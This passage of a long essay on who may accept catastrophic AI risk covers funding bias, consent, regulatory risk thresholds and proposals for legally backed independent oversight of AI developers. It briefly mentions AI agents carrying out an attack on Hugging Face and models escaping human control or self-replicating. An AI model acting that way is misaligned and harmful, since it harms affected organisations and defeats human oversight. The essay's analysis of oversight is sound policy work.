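Averaging the estimates almost removes the problem if the errors are independent. If the errors are identical, the curse disappears, but only because ten firms are no better informed than one, and they all go ahead together in the 31% of cases where they are wrong. So a developer cannot dismiss the problem by pointing out that the whole industry thinks alike. Sharing evidence is the better reply, but OpenAI has said it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which suggests that developers do not share much.

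Amodei would probably also object to the example's assumption that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it. If the risk depends on how carefully a company builds, the most optimistic firm might be optimistic because it is the most careful. That would be a good reason to trust it, provided outsiders could tell careful firms from those that only think they are.

Institutions can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without anyone having to be modest. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on for further development, because many later stages are meant to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future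 AI as a case of all three. He adds that estimates of extreme risks rest more on theory than on data, so people's views of them differ widely, which makes the curse worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection, based on history. It cites Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis among those who did great good by acting against the views of people around them. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to its specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the history, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset too much deference to authority. That defence doesn't fit AI companies very well, because investors have rewarded them for going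 ahead, whereas Tubman risked her life by acting alone.

### What funding does to research

The curse would affect charities as much as companies, but companies also earn money from a favourable answer. People are prone to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence partly by whether its conclusion suits them. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on a product may accept a reassuring result at once but ask for a worrying one to be rechecked, without noticing the double standard.

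The best evidence on how much funding matters comes from medicine, where researchers usually disclose who paid for a trial. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The reviewers combined the results as risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

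| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

At a ratio of 1.27, if 60 in every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 in every 100 sponsored studies would too. The reviewers rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The last row suggests that part of the bias enters when researchers describe their findings.

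Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and they were better at keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). A company can do all of this properly and still choose a question likely to favor its product. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another dose of the same drug or another of the company's own products, so they could not show whether a competitor's drug was better. Some of the difference could also have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of the products most likely to succeed.

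The effect may be larger in other fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the research. Odds ratios make differences look bigger than risk ratios do. If half of the independent papers were favourable, for example, four to eight times the odds would mean that 80 to 89% of the manufacturer-funded papers were favourable. Even so, none of the 16 experiments funded by industry alone reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 that had mixed funding or none from industry.

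AI developers have at least as much freedom to shape their evidence as drug companies do. They choose many of the tests, decide when they have tested enough, and can sum up the result in a word such as "low" without giving a probability. A drug trial normally has an outcome that researchers can count, and a regulator examines the results before the drug goes on sale. AI risk assessment relies much more on judgement, so a developer's interests could affect the conclusion more.

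But the comparison has limits. Medical researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship because they have thousands of studies with different sponsors, while nobody has a comparable set of independent risk reports on the same AI models. The Cochrane findings are also weakest on harms, the point most relevant here. Only four papers compared them, the evidence was very low in quality, and the confidence interval includes both no effect and almost a tripling. The clearest finding is about whether products work, which is closer to a developer's claims about benefits or safeguards than to its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

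Still, the medical figures give a rough idea of how much a bias of that size would matter. In the earlier example, a "low risk" report lowered an outsider's estimate of danger from 10% to about 1.2% if the developer would wrongly give that report for only one in ten dangerous models. A rise from 60 favourable studies to 76 is like reversing 16 of the 40 unfavourable ones. If a developer's interests reversed the same share of bad news about its models, it would report "low risk" for 46% of the dangerous ones, and its report should lower her estimate only to about 5%. Nobody knows the real figure for AI, but with these numbers the reassurance would be much weaker but still worth something.

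### Money in AI safety

Outsiders who distrust the companies might turn to independent safety researchers, many of whom also depend on money from the AI industry or expect to. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest funders. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Stan notes that this is a projection and that nobody has committed the money.

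Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which WFTV values at $112 billion based on the price at the listing. The pledge weakens the wish to get rich as a motive. But someone who wants to fund medical research or AI safety with their shares still has a reason to want the shares to be worth more, and may feel better about that reason than about wanting personal wealth.

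Anthropic's employees may give some of their money to the people who check the company's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review it. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a nonprofit that owns no shares could still hope for gifts from people who do. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy.

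Critics also worry about which ideas the money will support. In the same post, Karnofsky favoured measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down, which some critics consider motivated reasoning. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But a funder might also turn down a campaign for a pause because it thinks a pause would be a mistake. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason was decisive, and the funder may not be sure either.

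The writer Kevin Bass went further in September 2026, claiming that Anthropic was using stories of AI doom to raise the value of a stake linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune has paid for much of Coefficient Giving's work. Bass said that the stake helped to fund METR, an organisation that assesses Anthropic's models and says it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claims but states that Protos has not evaluated whether they are true. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Berger said that they did not go to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz therefore acknowledges that the stake exists, but Bass's account of how Anthropic uses it remains an allegation.

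### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers who write about AI often help to shape opinion on which risks are acceptable, and they too have begun to take the industry's money. In an open letter published in July 2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. About 170 people had signed it by the time the two explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026). The disclosures would cover jobs, consultancy, grants and investments. According to the extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026), they would also cover ties that involve no payment, such as free access to a company's data or models and close relationships with its employees.

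O'Connor and Callender, who have both studied how industries influence science, think a company can mislead the public without paying anyone to say something false. For example, a soft drinks company can fund sound research on exercise so that people hear less about sugar. An AI company could similarly support philosophers who already believe that a world without work would be good. The philosophers would be sincere and their papers might be sound, but readers would see more papers on that side of the question than they would have without the company's money.

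Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, agrees that authors should disclose financial ties to it. But in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) doubts that these ties have distorted the field much. He argues that most work in AI ethics is critical of the technology, and that academics find it easier to publish criticism and to win grants by identifying problems. AI also threatens their teaching and perhaps their status. He thinks that a few enthusiasts with industry funding make the literature slightly less one-sided.

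Callender replied in the comments on the letter that a minority can still do great damage. He wrote that public bodies and nonprofits paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, and that a handful of scientists had a large influence on climate change denial. Kumar answered that professional and social pressures still distort philosophy more, and in the opposite direction. Neither measured these influences, so their exchange doesn't settle which is stronger, but both agree that readers should know who funded the work.

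Readers can learn from a disclosure that an author has an interest, but not how much that interest changed the work. Disclosure would also do nothing about the unilateralist's curse, which can arise without any such interest. The letter's supporters may eventually want more than disclosure, although Callender told one commenter that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, not for philosophers to cut ties with industry.

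### Interests on every side

People who warn about AI have interests too. A campaigner may depend on donors who fear the technology, and a researcher who has predicted disaster for years may find it hard to admit that things are going well. Advocates of regulation can be secretive about money. Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, gave political committees at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that the group did not use it to influence federal elections. On the other side, Build American AI, which promotes the lighter federal rules that OpenAI prefers, does not disclose its donors either.

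Few critics of AI stand to gain anything like the billions of dollars that a founder of a leading company does. But an outsider who discounts the companies' claims because of their motives and accepts their critics' claims at face value is taking sides. She should ask how likely each side would be to say the same thing if it were false.

A developer's conflict of interest gives an outsider no reason to believe the opposite of what the developer says. Suppose the developer would report "low risk" for every model, safe or dangerous. An outsider who started with a 10% estimate of danger should then ignore the report and stay at 10%. Discounting the report only stops it from lowering her estimate, so she would need other evidence to raise it.

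How much to discount a developer's claim depends on how easily outsiders can check it. Customers will find out from their bills if Claude Opus 5.5 is not as cheap to run as Anthropic has said, but nobody outside the company can as easily check its view that severe, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely".

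## The case that accepting the risk is not the developers' decision

Some critics would object to an AI company releasing its next model even if the company had nothing to gain from the release and had estimated the risk perfectly. A surgeon may know exactly how likely an operation is to kill a patient, but she still needs the patient's permission to operate. Similarly, outsiders could defer to a developer on every matter of fact and still deny that it has the right to accept a catastrophic risk on their behalf.

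### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so anyone sensible would say no.

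Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. A model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also endanger eight billion people. Unlike the driver, who asks his passengers, Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

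The size of the stakes is the least clear-cut of these reasons, since larger benefits can justify a larger risk. The lack of permission is a problem regardless of the benefits or the outcome. No catastrophe followed when OpenAI released GPT-5 later that month, but that didn't give the company the right to take the risk, just as clearing the gap wouldn't have given the driver the right to try it without asking.

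How the public could give consent is less clear. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. If everyone had a veto over AI, any one of eight billion people could stop it, and Häggström accepts that the same rule would have halted much of the progress that made people richer. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that a weaker right, which left people unable to opt out, should not be called informed consent. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held.

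Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, blames governments for letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he called this "a total dereliction of duty". In an interview summarised in esguniversity's *Playing Russian Roulette With Humanity*, he also objected that the public never consented. Russell argued that society would shut down a nuclear plant if its engineer admitted to having no real answer to the danger of an explosion. He assumes that governments can give or refuse permission on everyone's behalf, so his standard is less demanding than requiring each person's consent.

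### The Trinity test

Häggström finds one precedent for risking everything. Before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, and so on around the world.

The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, so the reaction would die out. But they ended their report by saying that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a similar caveat in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company thought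 the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, said that more research was needed to characterise such risks fully, and released the model.

The dates weaken the comparison. The physicists' report is from 1946, the year after the test, so its last sentence does not show how much doubt remained when the test went ahead. William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, gives a different account in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*. He writes that the calculations had ruled out the danger beyond reasonable doubt before the test, and he can imagine accepting the test on that evidence. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

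If Saunders is right about the history, AI developers cannot yet meet the standard set at Trinity. The physicists knew from theory which two quantities to compare. Developers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a new model will turn against people, so Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on tests, experience and judgement.

The Trinity test also had more public authority behind it than a company's product launch, because a government carried it out in wartime. But as Saunders points out, most of Congress knew nothing about the project. The United States also did not ask other countries, which would have burned too if the test had ignited the atmosphere.

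### Overwhelming evidence of net benefit

Saunders proposes two principles for decisions that might lead to disaster. Decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and they should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He does not limit conflicts to financial ones, because he thinks people who have spent years building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. Ideally, the general public and people in other countries would also have a say. He accepts secrecy when there is a specific threat, but does not think the mere possibility of a leak justifies consulting nobody.

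Saunders wants a written case that covers the costs to the rest of society, examines the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and goes to independent reviewers. He also wants the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin, in case the calculations are wrong. He writes that benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, though ten times might be. He ranks the possible evidence of safety from mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI, down to "vibes". He puts patching dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause near the bottom, because the developer cannot know how many similar problems remain.

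By this standard, the published case for Claude Opus 5.5 is lopsided, because Anthropic argues in far more detail about the model's risks than about its benefits to society.

Saunders began thinking about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. By his account, the first draft did not specify whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" risk level, and a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such a model, and he credits the company for making that commitment. He remained uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the company's safety advisers on whether a model was safe enough, and he later resigned.

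A company could satisfy one of his principles and not the other. Excellent evidence would not give it the authority to decide for everyone, so better risk reports alone cannot answer the objection that it lacks standing. A parliament with full authority could still approve a reckless project.

### How much extinction risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) built a simple model of the choice between growth and survival. It shows how much two people can disagree about that tradeoff even if they agree on all the facts about AI.

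In the first version, each year of using advanced AI makes people richer by a percentage *g* and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If *v* is that multiple, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, so people should carry on. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones made up these risk figures to illustrate the model, but they show how a difference too small for anyone to measure today could reverse the decision.

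As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money, so *v* rises. With a 1% yearly risk, they should stop running the AI when *v* reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks much faster, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

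In the second version, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on how much growth AI brings and whether it also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

| Attitude to risk | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
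|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little to well-being when *γ* is 2 or 3, because well-being then has a ceiling. At *γ* = 2, if death scores zero and an average American life today scores 6, the best possible life scores 7. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, a jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

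Longer lives make a much bigger difference. Jones explains that gains in life expectancy are in the same units as the risk of extinction, so they are not subject to the limit on how much extra money can benefit people. In the infinite-wealth case with *γ* = 2, giving later generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because those generations would also live longer.

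Suppose everyone agreed that AI would bring 10% growth, leave life expectancy unchanged and carry a 3% risk of extinction. Someone with a *γ* of 2 should accept the gamble and someone with a *γ* of 3 should refuse it, and neither would be mistaken about AI. Economists can try to estimate *γ* from how people behave, but they would be measuring the public's preferences, on which AI developers have no special expertise.

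Even people with the same *γ* may disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from growth than the rich, and so should be more willing to gamble. By that logic, the billionaires who run AI companies should be unusually cautious, unless they care about something other than their own consumption or think the risk is tiny. People cannot each choose their own level of risk, because a catastrophe would kill the cautious and the bold alike.

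The model also depends on the moral assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His figures also mark only the point at which a gamble breaks even. Applying Saunders's tenfold margin would reduce the 4.9% in the table to about 0.5%.

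### Limits in other industries

In other dangerous industries, companies rarely decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the risk thresholds that regulators use, which are stated levels of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

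According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have three main ways of setting limits on acceptable risk. They look at the risks people already accept in ordinary life, copy the limits used in other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable chance ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. These regulators have far better data than AI developers and still disagree by a factor of 100,000, which suggests that their limits depend on values as well as evidence.

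In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the limit for a risk imposed on a member of the public "in the wider interest of society" at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, people may have to tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

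If a catastrophe that would kill everyone had a 1% chance of happening in a given year, each person would have a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it that year, which is 100 times HSE's limit. This would roughly double the average person's annual risk of death, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 averaged over a lifetime.

HSE has a separate test for accidents at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people. It considers the risk of such an accident intolerable if it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The 1% risk would be 50 times that limit, without allowing for the difference between 50 deaths and eight billion.

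HSE calls its limits guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and it developed its test for large accidents with industrial plants in mind. The 1% figure is also only an illustration. But the gap is wide. To meet the limit for individuals, the yearly risk of extinction would have to be below 0.01%, and no developer has shown that its work meets such a standard.

HSE's limit also differs from Jones's calculation, which sets no fixed upper bound on risk and can justify almost any danger if the benefit is large enough. HSE treats risks above its limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases, because it starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below the limit, it weighs costs and benefits much as an economist would. Someone who thinks developers have no right to gamble with other people's lives is asking for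 a limit like HSE's.

A limit on risk must also specify what it covers. American regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit roughly equal to their sum. Scope matters even more for AI because companies release models so often. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development, a figure he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

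Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. They do not think companies should simply treat a threshold as a strict limit, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They write that companies can start experimenting with thresholds now, but that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

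### Risk compared with what?

Developers sometimes judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this usually makes sense for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, since a company should not have to answer for attacks that would have happened anyway. But they point out that nobody has settled what the baseline should be.

Suppose terrorists would have a 1% chance each year of starting a deadly pandemic without AI. Models already on sale raise the chance to 1.5%, and a new model would raise it to 1.6%. A rival is about to release a model that would have the same effect. If the limit on added risk is 0.3 percentage points, the answer depends entirely on the comparison:

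| Baseline | Added risk (percentage points) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 | No |
| Models already on sale | 0.1 | Yes |
| Models on sale plus the rival's next model | 0 | Yes |

Comparing each model with those already on sale also lets risk build up unnoticed. If ten releases each added 0.1 percentage points of risk, all ten would pass, but together they would add one percentage point. Including rivals' future models in the comparison is even worse because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

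Marginal risk is a poor measure of dangers that AI itself creates, such as a model escaping human control. That risk would be zero without AI, so all of it counts as marginal. A developer can claim a lower marginal risk only by arguing that others would build the dangerous system anyway.

Even when one developer could not prevent the harm by stopping, that doesn't settle who may impose the risk. If two factories each release enough poison into a river to kill everyone downstream, each owner can truthfully say that closing his own factory would save nobody. The people downstream still have a complaint against both owners, and a strong reason to want someone with authority over both.

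### Permission without unanimity

Every technology puts some people at risk without their agreement. A new motorway will probably kill someone who opposed it. HSE estimates that electricity carries a risk of death of around one in a million a year, and says it saves many more lives than it takes. A rule against all imposed risk would therefore make people less safe. But this supports allowing small risks under public rules, and the risk from electricity is at about the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. Survivors can also change the rules after an ordinary accident, which would be impossible after extinction.

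Delay imposes risks too. If AI could cure a disease, the people who die of it during a pause never agreed to wait. In Jones's model, the strength of this reply depends on how much AI would improve health and how much safer a delay would make AI. Suppose, in his case of 10% growth with *γ* = 2, that waiting would cut the risk of extinction from 4% to 1%. If AI made people richer but no healthier, even a 30-year wait would be better than going ahead at once. If AI also halved the death rate, a wait of more than about five years would be worse.

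Someone who expects great medical advances can reasonably oppose a long pause, even if continuing development carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. A patient with a year to live might accept a far greater risk than a healthy parent of small children. But a developer has no more right to settle such conflicts between members of the public than the patient or the parent has.

Elected governments often settle such conflicts. HSE based its test for large accidents on the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where industrial plants stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. People who answered to voters made the decision after seeing an estimate of the risk, though individual residents had no veto. A government could do the same for AI, which would greatly weaken the objection that a private company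 had decided for everyone.

This has arguably already happened in the United States. Donald Trump, an elected president, had heard the warnings when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September and let the companies continue. That gives the companies some democratic permission. But he did not state how much risk he was accepting, whereas the ministers in the Canvey Island case could.

Opinion surveys could show whether voters agree, but only if the questions give the size of the risk, the likely benefit and the option of waiting. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries her has not said whether she would accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer.

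Even if Americans clearly voted to accept the risk, most of the people exposed to it would have had no vote. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill, and their government can justify accepting a risk for them much more easily than for everyone else.

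## The case for independent oversight backed by law

To decide how much AI risk its citizens should bear, a government needs facts about the models, and it currently gets most of them from developers. Supporters of independent oversight think a developer's claims should count only as far as someone with no stake in the answer can check them. They also want someone with legal authority to act on the findings.

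Independent testing and the legal power to block releases achieve little without each other. Suppose that 100 models await release, ten of them are dangerous, and every developer reports "low risk". An independent tester catches six of the ten dangerous models and wrongly fails nine of the 90 safe ones. If nobody can act on the results, the public learns that 15 models failed, but developers can still sell all ten dangerous ones. If a regulator blocks every model that fails, only four dangerous models reach the market, although the public also loses nine safe ones. A regulator who could block models but had no independent tests would have only the developers' identical reports to go on.

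### Four strengths of oversight

Oversight comes in four broad strengths:

- Disclosure: the developer must publish its tests, safeguards and serious incidents, or report them to an agency.
- Audit: an outsider examines the developer's records, staff or models and reports on what the company has claimed.
- Approval before release: the developer cannot offer a model to customers until someone outside the company agrees.
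- Power to halt or withdraw: an authority can stop a training run, end a model's use inside the company or take it off the market.

Disclosure takes little effort and lets critics look for gaps in a developer's reasoning, but they see only what the company chose to measure and write down. An auditor can examine the evidence behind what the company disclosed. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company that faithfully follows a lax framework will pass. The audit adds more if the auditor can also fail a company because its framework isn't good enough.

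Requiring approval before release makes the most difference when the evidence is unclear, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that could otherwise sell its model after an inconclusive audit would have to wait. *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece in Observer, recommends treating AI models like new drugs, which companies can keep developing but cannot sell until they have passed safety tests. The comparison works less well for dangers that arise before release. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, only an authority with power over training and internal use could have intervened.

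Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can then use to run it. No authority can withdraw the copies people have downloaded, so approval before release is the last good chance to stop a dangerous model of this kind.

### What Amodei asks for

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly asked lawmakers to require disclosure. Amodei explained why in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 the company already feared that AI could help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written too early might have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst dangers, which he says had happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. The company therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that legislators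 could use the evidence to write better-targeted rules later.

By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A government agency could run the tests itself or authorise private organisations and inspect their work.

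Anthropic released a more detailed legislative framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

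In September, Amodei set out three steps for slowing AI progress. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of every other frontier company.

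In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and a hostile column, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), give the main details:

- Risk assessment: a developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales.
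- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them, and they could come directly from the government.
- A speed limit: a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Pacing: an agency would set thresholds of capability and block any model that crossed one without adequate safeguards.

The June proposal concerned the release of finished models. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop Anthropic from training a model. He also opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws in most areas, or shield companies that complied with it from liability for harm. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

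Mowshowitz supports all this but doubts that the risk reports and audits would constrain companies, because a company could meet every formal requirement with a report that revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one document written to comply with California's law and another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. He argues that the leading developers publish revealing reports when they accept the purpose of reporting, and that a law cannot easily force a reluctant company to do the same.

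### Who should write the rules

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to his role in designing the rules. In his reply to the September essay, Karpf argued that the proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already follows. He also argued that the company would want to revise any that got in its way. He called it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, and cited former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's view that the commission could already be much tougher on AI companies.

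Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks cooperate because they fear heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He wrote that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, he argued, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in the company. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron more than bank supervision. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

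The two men are closer on compulsion than Karpf's article suggests. Amodei called in September for governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November he proposed that the evaluators could be government employees. The two men still disagree about how much say a developer should have over the details.

Enron also shows that requiring independent audits by law is not enough. American law already required them for public companies, but Enron chose its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and in 2000 paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a public board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them.

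An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how the researchers randomly gave some factories a different system. They assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking would work less well for AI, because the risk from a model is much harder to measure than the pollution from a smokestack. But a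 government could assign auditors and pay them from a central fund without any advance in the science of testing models.

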